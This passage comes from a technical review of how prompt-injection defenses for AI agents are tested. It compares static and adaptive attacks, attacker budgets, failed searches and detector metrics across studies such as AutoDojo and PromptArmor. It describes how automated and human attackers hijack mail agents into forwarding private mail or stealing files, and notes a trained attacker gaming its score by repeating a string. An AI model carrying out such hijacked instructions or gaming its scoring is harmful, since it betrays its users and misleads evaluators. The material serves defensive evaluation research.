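| Language model that revises its attempts | The general kinds of defense, but not which one is in use or what the user will ask | The number of user tasks each text hijacked | Six new texts per attacker goal, each run on several user tasks | Yes, with public code, though the results vary |
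| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | The published method of the defense | The system's output and a score | 32 sessions of five tries per example, plus training | No, because it starts from a closed model |
| Team of agents | Strategies that worked against an older model | The agent's response, a score and notes from teammates | Up to 320 tries per scenario | Partly, because the Gemini models ran with their outer defenses off |
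| Human testers | The user's task and the attacker's goal, but not the defense | A live view of the agent's tool calls | $20,000 in prizes for more than 500 people | No, because a new competition draws different people |

An adaptive attacker needs feedback on how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. If it is told only success or failure and every text fails, it has no basis for choosing which one to improve. In the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, a language model revises its texts over as many as 800 tries, and a second model rates each try from 1 to 10. Kurakin and colleagues give 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker wants and divide the remaining 0.6 among the tool's arguments.

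Giving the attacker more feedback can make it weaker. When *AutoDojo* told its attacker why each text had failed and how the detector had scored it, the attack success rate over cases fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker had started writing texts that passed the detector but no longer persuaded the agent. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, attackers did better when they could read the target model's reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible.

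An adaptive attacker also exploits errors in the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the trained attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This made the model likely to echo the string, so the higher score was a poor measure of the defense. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A scoring flaw that a fixed text would rarely trigger can account for much of an adaptive attacker's success.

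Other people's attackers are difficult to reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues note that most research teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. But the code is public for *AutoDojo* and for PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so Kurakin and colleagues are too pessimistic in naming Prompt Siren, from Facebook Research, as the only open adaptive attacker that others can reproduce. Even with public code, a later run may get a different result if it uses a different version of a hosted model.

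### From static to adaptive tests

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gave an early warning about static tests. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted AgentDojo's published attacks better than most models. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks, then measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest published attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the tasks were held back, the increase cannot come from tailoring the text to particular requests. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the testers had not used when writing them.

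CAISI then took five attacker goals and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on every try, the rate after 25 tries would have been nearly 100%. It was lower because some attacks almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them, while others work most of the time. The goals ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

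In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defenses, most of which had been introduced in papers reporting attack success rates near zero. For each defense, Nasr's team chose the attack they expected to work best. They tested eight of the defenses on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and counted a defense as failing a scenario if their search found a working attack text within 800 tries.

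The table gives the rates over scenarios for seven of these defenses with two models. Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
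|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth defense was Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. The other four defenses were tested differently. The trained attacker always succeeded against StruQ, another training method, and against Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported almost no missed attacks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, but these two matter less here because they defend against users who try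 to get harmful answers out of a model.

The GPT-5 Mini columns show most clearly what a static test can miss. All eight static rates are zero, even with no defense, but the search rates range from 47% to 81%. Protect AI's search rate is higher than the rate with no defense, but the two rates cover different scenarios because the researchers left out some attacker goals for that detector.

Some of the defenses still made attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered the share of lost scenarios from 100% to 71%, and the median number of tries in successful searches rose from 13 to 46. But it also lowered benign utility from 74% to 39%.

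One objection to these tests is that the attackers had too much help. In the tests of detectors, the search attacker saw the detector's confidence score and whether it had raised an alarm. The stranger writing to the inbox agent would see neither. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume the attacker knows how a defense works, since a defense that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. In their tests of MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

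Human testers did better still. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario independently, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

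Attack success rates per human submission differ greatly from rates per scenario. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard on. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge and how long they kept trying. Submission rates from an open competition are therefore a poor way to compare safeguards.

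### AutoDojo's evaluation loop

Competitions and searches of 800 tries are too expensive to repeat for every change to an agent. *AutoDojo* is a cheaper adaptive test that runs without people. Its attacker controls one piece of content, such as the stranger's message, and has one goal, such as getting private mail forwarded. The attacker isn't given the user's request in advance, so its text has to work across many requests. In the inbox, one user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail and another for the time of a meeting, and the agent would read the stranger's message in both cases.

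The loop starts with existing attack texts and scores each by the number of user tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal:

score of text *x* = number of user tasks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal after reading *x*

A language model then examines the five best texts so far and their scores, proposes why some worked and others failed, and uses this diagnosis to write one new text. The environment runs the agent, with its defenses on, over the same user tasks and adds the new score to the list. After six rounds, the loop returns the best text it has written. Scoring over several tasks also separates a text that worked once by luck from one that works reliably.

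*AutoDojo* tested ten defenses with five small or inexpensive models. The main results cover 389 cases in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. The paper left out Workspace because in trial runs the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases, which would have given the attacker little to learn from. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with attack success rates over cases:

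| Defense | How it works | Benign utility | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool output | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool outputs | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detector; removes flagged sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector; removes flagged sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
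| ProtectAI | Detector; removes flagged sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that deletes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Permits only tool calls that fit a policy derived from the request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls and checks departures from the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the request alone and restricts where data can go | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
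| ROPE | Blocks sensitive details that come from untrusted content | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the static attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in more than a quarter of cases. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, yet the adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the static attack did against the same model with no detector.

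The four defenses at the bottom of the table held up best. They limit what the agent may do, so rewording the message helps the attacker less than it does against a detector that looks for suspicious text. CaMeL was the most secure but lost more than half of the model's benign utility. ROPE lost much less, but several of its developers also wrote *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be useful. The figures for Progent and DRIFT are lower bounds. To save money, the researchers ran the loop with a cheaper model inside these two defenses, then measured the finished attacks against a version with a different model.

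The ranking changes on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. Progent was still fairly secure, but it cut GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, stopping most of the legitimate work. ROPE kept benign utility at 43.3%.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one, as in the table's first row. To measure what the revision adds, *AutoDojo* requires its attacker to return a newly written text even if an existing one scored higher. A real attacker would use the better text. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, a tester should run both kinds of attack and count a scenario as lost if either succeeds.

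Vague user requests, which make an undefended agent easier to hijack, also weaken detectors. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where the user had left out only details such as an amount, and 54.2% where the user had let the content the agent read determine the action. The last rate is uncertain because that group contains only 24 cases built on four user tasks. When a request is this vague, an attacker can present the goal as ordinary information, so a detector trained to find instructions has little to recognize. Such requests also weaken some defenses that restrict actions. Progent let through 5 of the 24 cases with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 2 with GPT-4o-mini.

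### A team of agents with unrelated goals

By late 2026, human-written attacks from the Gray Swan competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues asked whether those models had learned to ignore planted instructions or whether the attackers had become too weak to expose a remaining vulnerability.

They generated 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request and need not cause harm. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker. This departs from the principle that an attacker's goal should be harmful, because a model may refuse to steal data when it recognizes theft but still follow other instructions from the same source. Unrelated goals test whether the model keeps to the user's instructions when its knowledge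 of security doesn't help.

The resulting rates don't measure how often attacks would cause harm, because a model that would record a false heart rate might still refuse to forward private mail. The scenarios would also be awkward for testing a detector that screens proposed actions, since it could reasonably label the health entry as harmless. The endpoint covers only the agent's next step after reading the attack, so a tool call counts as a success even if a later safeguard would have stopped it.

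For each scenario, sixteen agents worked in eight pairs. Each pair started with a different strategy, and each agent could test up to 20 texts, for a maximum of 320 tries. The agents could see the best texts found so far and leave notes for one another. The search stopped as soon as one text worked.

The most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon. With Gemini 4 Argon also acting as the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and 66% after all 320. Between those two points, resistance fell from 34% to 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 31% to 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in at most 5% of scenarios after 150 tries and 1% after 320. The Gemini models ran without the classifiers and other defenses Google places around them, so these figures describe the models rather than the products.

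In a smaller test, a version of the agent team running on GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defenses on, using AgentDojo's harmful goals. It broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The same Gemini model had resisted only 3% of attacks at 150 tries without the outer defenses and with unrelated goals. The two tests differed in attacker, goals, budget and defenses, so the gap between their results does not measure how much the outer defenses contribute.

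### Why a success rate needs its budget

Gemini 4 Argon's attack success rate was 13% or 34%, depending on when the tester stopped counting. Both are correct, and either is misleading without the number of tries. For a search that stops at its first success, let *T* be the try at which it succeeds in a given scenario. The attack success rate over scenarios at budget *k* is then:

attack success rate at *k* = scenarios with *T* ≤ *k* ÷ all scenarios

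This rate can only rise as *k* grows, and a plot of it against *k* is called a budget curve. If every try had the same small chance of working in every scenario, a rate of 13% after 150 tries would imply a rate of about 26% after 320 (1 − 0.87^(320/150)). The observed rate was 34%, which would fit an attacker that learns from earlier tries, but with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

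The budget at which an attack's results level off can differ between environments. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, *AutoDojo* reached 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Results in the banking and Slack environments had leveled off by the sixth round, but most of the increase in the travel environment came later, so a tester who stopped at six rounds would have had a poor estimate for travel.

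A curve can also stay low for a long time and then jump. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, had an adaptive attacker try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions, with ten attacks per round. The attacker was the user, so this was not indirect prompt injection, but the budget matters in the same way. After 25 rounds, none of the defenses had failed completely. In longer runs, the five that relied on a model to recognize or resist the attack leaked their secrets at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, each time after many rounds with almost no progress. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result is partly due to the scoring, which also looked for exact copies and would have missed a secret that the chatbot had disguised.

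The attacker's budget may include what it learns from earlier scenarios as well as its number of tries in each one. In the DeepMind study, the attacking team normally began with a fixed list of strategies. Kurakin and colleagues also gave it an empty list and let it add whatever worked, so lessons from one scenario carried over to the next. With Gemini 4 Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance at 150 tries per scenario was 35% when the list stayed empty and 5% when it could grow. With a growing list, the scenarios were also no longer independent, since each result could depend on earlier ones.

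Comparisons between attackers also depend on the budget. *AutoDojo* first compared its attacker with four others that had the same number of tries, and its attacker did best against nearly every defense. Two of the others were trained by reinforcement learning and need many tries before they improve. With the much larger training budgets their developers had used, both did better against nearly every defense, and one of them, PISmith, improved substantially. *AutoDojo*'s attacker still did best against eight of the defenses.

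A useful report gives the number of tries per scenario, the attacking model, the feedback it received, and whether it could apply what it learned in one scenario to another. It also defines a try, since one round in *AutoDojo* runs a text on several user tasks and one round in the chatbot study contains ten attacks. The report should also specify whether a text had to work once or repeatedly. A text that succeeded once in 320 tries proves that the agent can fail, but the same text may not work when an attacker plants it in a real inbox. Rerunning each successful text on fresh copies of the environment shows how often it works.

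A realistic budget depends on the product. An attacker who sends 320 strange e-mails to one person may be noticed, but anyone who can open an account with the same mail assistant can test attacks there and send the victim only the text that worked.

### When a search finds nothing

A search for successful attacks can fail because the system is secure or because the attacker is weak. In the DeepMind study, three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon with 150 tries per scenario, and none of them succeeded in any of the 100 scenarios. A tester with only those attackers would have reported perfect resistance. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, with the same number of tries, it succeeded in 13 scenarios.

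Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, ran into this problem when testing their own defense, which trains models to behave the same way with and without an injection in a tool's output. For a Gemma model, this training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered benign utility by one percentage point. They then tried the adaptive attacker PISmith, using its developers' code and settings. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero.

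The zero reward meant that the attacker had never started to learn. PISmith's training method generates a group of attack texts and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage of text *i* = reward of text *i* − average reward of the group

If every text in the group earns zero reward, every advantage is also zero, and training does not favor any text over another. The attacker may use its full budget without improving. Dhouib and colleagues therefore did not report the failed runs as evidence of robustness, and they limited their security claims to static attacks. If they had published a table of zeros for adaptive attacks, many readers would have taken it as strong evidence of robustness.

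Testers can check whether a failed search is evidence about the safeguards by running the same attacker, with the same budget, against the agent with its safeguards off. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defended agent shows nothing about the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues had this control, and their search broke every scenario on the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model resists almost every attack even without safeguards, testers can use a weaker model or a defense that others have already broken. Testers can also look at how partial scores changed during the search. An attacker whose scores were rising when the budget ran out probably needed more tries, and one whose scores never moved may need better feedback.

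Even a search that passes these checks sets only a lower limit on what attackers can do. It can prove that a system is vulnerable by finding one text that works, but if every text it tries fails, an untried one might still succeed.

### What static tests are good for

Adaptive tests take enough resources to limit what researchers can measure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have taken too many resources. On a small Qwen model, the success rate of the most successful attack against each defense averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the researchers chose the 40 cases because they were vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from the selection.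 Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would take few resources and would separate the effect of selection from the effect of adaptive attacks.

Static tests are also better for detecting when a change has made an agent worse. Suppose the inbox agent's developers switch to a new model, and the share of successful attacks rises from 2% to 9% on the same messages. The attacker has not changed, so the cause must be the new model or variation between runs, which repeated runs can measure. An adaptive attacker might have found better attacks the second time by chance. A static test also takes little compute, so developers can run it after every change to the model, its instructions or a detector's threshold.

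If static attacks that have been public for years often succeed against an agent, its developers don't need an elaborate search to know that it is unsafe. A static attack can also be enough to show that a detector disrupts the user's task. With PromptGuard 2 on the Gemma model, Dhouib and colleagues found that the attack success rate over cases fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

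Low success rates for static attacks become less informative as developers train models and detectors on the public texts or close variants of them. Testers can slow this by adding the texts that their adaptive attackers discover to the static collection. *AutoDojo* comes with a library of such texts for different models and defenses. Once saved, these texts are static too, so they show only whether an old weakness has returned. A new detector or model needs a new search, because the attacker wrote the saved texts to get past the old one.

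## Measuring the detector inside the running agent

The tester can use the runs that show whether an attacker succeeds to measure how well the inbox agent's two detectors work. The tester keeps a log with one row for every item a detector checks, including those it lets pass. Each row holds the text exactly as the detector received it, the score, the verdict, the threshold in force and a label for whether the item carries an attack, which only the tester can add. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, which documents a detector that checks both proposed tool calls and their results, describes an output with most of these fields: a confidence between 0 and 1, the threshold, the verdict, the user's goal and the action under review.

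The detector should run in shadow mode while the tester collects these rows. If it blocks, a run may end at the first alarm, and the tester can't log what the agent would have read next. Scores are more useful than verdicts because the tester can use them to compute recall and the false positive rate at any threshold without running the agent again. This works only for static attacks, since an adaptive attacker would have written different texts against a different threshold.

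A judging model may also give different verdicts on the same item. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai ran a judge called FlowJudge three times on the same function calls to test whether it could spot faulty ones. Its recall was 52% every time, but the agreement between any two runs, corrected for chance, was only about 0.26 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Because individual verdicts can change even when recall does not, a log for this kind of detector needs several verdicts per item.

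### Labels and units

A tool result carries an attack if it contains the planted text, which a program can check. Labeling every result that contains an instruction as an attack would be a poor substitute because, as *SecFid* points out, ordinary e-mails include requests and documentation includes commands.

A detector's developers may have defined attacks more narrowly than the tester does. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for Meta's openly available classifier, defines a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped another label, for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, because it was too broad to be useful. An attack phrased as ordinary information can therefore be harmless by the detector's definition and still cause the agent to empty the mailbox. The tester should count it as a miss but mark it as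 outside the detector's definition, because lowering the threshold may not help with attacks the detector wasn't trained to find.

Proposed actions are harder to label. Forwarding an e-mail is malicious or legitimate depending on what the user asked for, and some cases remain unclear. *ToolSafe* (2026) rates individual tool calls on three levels and scores detectors in three ways: a strict mode treats borderline calls as unsafe, a loose mode treats them as safe, and an exact mode requires the detector to pick the right level. Positive examples are also scarce, because a detector of malicious actions can only catch what the agent proposes. If the agent obeys 1% of 600 attacks, the tester has six malicious actions to estimate recall from. Substituting a model that obeys more attacks would produce more examples, but the tester would then be measuring recall on that model's actions.

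A detector's score can depend on whether tool results or individual messages are counted. Suppose the mail tool returns twenty messages in one result, and one of them is an attack from a stranger. If the detector flags a newsletter and misses the attack, counting by result gives one correct detection, while counting by message gives one false alarm and one miss.

| Unit | Attacks | Harmless items | What the tester records |
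|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 19 | One miss and one false alarm |
| Tool result | 1 | 0 | One attack caught |
| Session | 1 | 0 | One attack caught |

If the system withholds the whole result after an alarm, even an alarm set off by a harmless message protects the user, but if it removes only the flagged message, the attack goes through. It seems best to count in the unit the safeguard acts on and to log which part of the text set off the alarm. For long texts, the detector may impose its own unit. Meta's classifier, for example, reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the system has to split a long e-mail and score each segment.

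Testing on whole sessions suits detectors that check whether the agent has drifted from the user's request. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* describes a model that compares the agent's reasoning and actions so far with the user's goal, which lets it catch steps that look harmless in isolation. But a single label for the whole session doesn't show when the harmful action happened. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of complete agent records, has one verdict per record and no labels for single steps, so a detector can get full credit for an alarm raised after the harmful action, such as sending an email. Testers who log the step of the first alarm can give credit only to alarms raised before that action.

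### ROC curves and the choice of threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

The AUC averages over the whole curve, including false positive rates of 30% or 60% that would make any product unusable. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is an even worse measure when attacks are rare. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate, often 1%, measures performance at a point on the curve where someone might run the detector.

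OpenAI tested its detector with several underlying models on 1,000 synthetic agent records, half of them containing unrelated or harmful tool calls or leaked data. These are three of the six models:

| Model | AUC | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 100% | 99.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 100% | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 69.5% | 0.0% |

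The smallest model has an AUC of 0.943 but catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. In OpenAI's other figures, the model's precision (the share of alerts that are real) is 98.2% at 80% recall. With 500 harmless records, that works out to about eight false alarms, a false positive rate of 1.6%. Recall therefore rises from zero to at least 80% as the false positive rate goes from 1% to 1.6%, most likely because many records have tied scores. If the model gives its top score to most of the attacks and to eight harmless records, no threshold can catch those attacks without also flagging those eight. A 1% false positive rate allows only five false alarms, so in that case, with three fewer harmless records in the tie, the model would have caught most of the attacks at that rate. Reaching 95% recall is a more serious problem for this model, because it would raise the false positive rate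 to about 42%.

According to Meta's model card, the two versions of Prompt Guard have similar AUCs, 0.987 for the first and 0.998 for the second. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second catches 97.5%.

The tester has to choose the threshold on different data from those used to report the result. Otherwise the threshold will fit accidents of the test set, and the published error rates will look better than later ones. Splitting the items at random isn't enough. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on new items from the same collections, but 0.912 when the classifier had never seen the test item's collection. Six collections held only attacks and five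 held only harmless text, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing the source, and another classifier did identify the right collection 96.6% of the time. For the inbox agent, this means choosing the threshold on some mailboxes and reporting results on others that have different user tasks, attack texts and writers.

The format of the text also affects detection. Mozilla.ai ran ten open detectors on attacks hidden in e-mails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in e-mails and 2% of those in tables. PIGuard caught 96% and 94%, but its precision of 79% on e-mails and 88% on tables implies that it flagged about a quarter of the 11,248 harmless prompts in both tests. Its precision was higher on tables only because that test had twice as many attacks. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective and still let harmless prompts through, but the published figures don't really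 support the second claim. The harmless prompts were ordinary chat requests, so the tests don't show how often any of the detectors would flag a harmless e-mail or table.

### False alarms in a long task

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, and for a single tool result it is. A task in which the agent reads 40 results has 40 chances of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

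1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

so a system that stops at any alarm would interrupt a third of such tasks with no attacker around. To interrupt only 1% of them, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.025% per result, or one in 4,000. That also affects the size of the test. A tester with 500 harmless results can't tell a rate of one in 4,000 from one in 1,000, since either would most likely produce no false alarms at all.

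Errors are often not independent. If the footer of a company's newsletter triggers a false alarm, the detector will flag every copy. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer tasks, so the share of interrupted tasks is below 33%, but the affected users get the same false alarm with every issue. Since the log records which task each item belongs to, the tester can count interrupted tasks directly and use the formula only to estimate the share for longer tasks.

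Delays add up too. OpenAI's detector runs before and after every tool call, and each check takes a median of four seconds with gpt-5. If the checks run one after another, 40 tool calls would add more than five minutes of waiting for 80 checks, or about two minutes with the default model.

### When attacks are rare

An operator who has people review the alerts needs to know how many will be real, and this depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one tool result in 10,000 carries an attack, and that the detector has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. A million results then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless results, which makes 9,999 false alerts. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, about one in 106. In general:

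precision = *p* × recall ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

where *p* is the share of items that carry an attack.

People tend to overlook *p* when they judge such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, its false positive rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do, and he suspected that a security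 officer would soon ignore a system whose alarms were wrong half the time.

Later experience supports his view. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or about two to thirteen a day. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Detectors in mail assistants will probably flag legitimate requests in the same way.

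The share of real alerts for a detector with 95% recall varies as follows:

| Attacks among all items | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a given mail assistant, so reporting a range of rows is more honest than reporting a single figure. The share of attacks in the test is certainly the wrong one to use. The smallest model's precision was 98.2% at 80% recall when half of OpenAI's records contained an attack. At the same threshold, its precision would be about 0.5% if one record in 10,000 contained an attack.

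### Detector errors beside the agent's outcomes

Few studies publish a detector's error rates together with what happened to the agent. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, do. Their detector is an ordinary language model that reads each tool result, decides whether it contains an injection, and quotes the injected text so that a program can delete it. The agent then carries on with the rest. They tested it on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and four static attacks. The names in parentheses are the models that did the detecting:

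| Detector | False positive rate | Recall | Utility under attack | Attack success rate, over scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-3.5) | 11.2% | 84.3% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1) | 0.6% | 99.9% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor (o4-mini) | 0.3% | 99.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa | 28.4% | 78.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 51.2% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

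DataSentinel hardly ever raised a false alarm and lowered the attack success rate by 16 points, yet the agent completed fewer tasks with it than with no detector. False alarms can't explain that loss, which probably comes from the correct alarms, if the system discarded the whole tool result along with the attack. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher false positive rate but raised utility under attack, because it removed the injection and kept the rest. Based on false positive rates alone, one would have expected DataSentinel to reduce utility less than PromptArmor.

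Dividing the attack success rate by the share of missed attacks doesn't give the rate at which missed attacks succeed. The error rates are averages over tool results and over the four attacks, while a scenario counts as lost if any of the four succeeds. The study also leaves out benign utility, so it's unknown how much false alarms interfere with the agent's work when there is no attack.

Shi and colleagues also changed the detector's operating point by editing its instructions instead of a threshold. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection", and without a definition it missed 60.2% of attacks and flagged 0.06% of harmless results. Adding a definition to its instructions lowered the misses to 15.7% but raised the false positive rate to 11.2%. The attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 6.8%, and utility under attack fell from 70.1% to 51.4%. A detector should therefore be measured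 again after its judging model's instructions are edited, just as it would be after a threshold change.

PromptArmor's near-perfect results have not been repeated in every test. Shi and colleagues tested it against an automated adaptive attacker, whose five best texts succeeded in 0.34% of scenarios. With PromptArmor off, those texts still succeeded in only 37.0%, compared with 70.5% for texts the same attacker had developed against the undefended agent, so its search against PromptArmor had produced weaker attacks. On the AppWorld tasks described earlier, the attacks by Wang and colleagues succeeded about 70% as often with PromptArmor as without it. Deleting text can also leave the user with an incomplete result. *SecFid* gives the example of a user who wants product reviews translated. If one review contains an injected sentence, a faithful translation includes that sentence as text. An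 assistant that drops it passes the security test but delivers an incomplete translation.

LlamaFirewall is a set of safeguards from Meta and, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), is in use there. It combines Prompt Guard 2, which screens incoming text; AlignmentCheck, which its developers still call experimental; and a checker for insecure code. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarizes the main results. On AgentDojo, with agents built on ten models, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% with a rate of 1%.

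These detector errors and outcomes come from different data. The two recall figures come from Meta's private collections, and according to the model card, the one for Prompt Guard 2 covers direct jailbreaks in English, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its rules. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors catch instructions hidden in an e-mail. It is also unclear whether the 2.5% is a rate per session or per check. If it is per session, AlignmentCheck would wrongly stop one session in forty. If it is per check, and the agent takes 40 steps with one check at each, AlignmentCheck would wrongly stop 64% of sessions, assuming independent errors.

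Meta's comparison of detectors is better designed. It sets every detector's threshold so that the agent loses 3% of its utility, then measures the share of attacks prevented on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% and ProtectAI 22.2%. In the 2024 AgentDojo study, a ProtectAI detector prevented about 86% of successful attacks but ruined two benign tasks in five. The detector versions and agent models may differ between the studies, but most of the gap probably comes from the operating point, since Meta allowed a much smaller loss of utility. In the *AutoDojo* tests, PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks to zero with a loss of utility similar to ProtectAI's in the 2024 study.

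Newer results for Prompt Guard 2 are less favorable. Fomin found that classifiers that read a model's activations did better than Prompt Guard 2 on indirect and agentic attacks at the same false positive rate. This may be partly because Prompt Guard 2 takes only text and has no input for the agent's tool definitions. A PromptGuard detector also did little to stop the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues.

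### From chat prompts to records of tool calls

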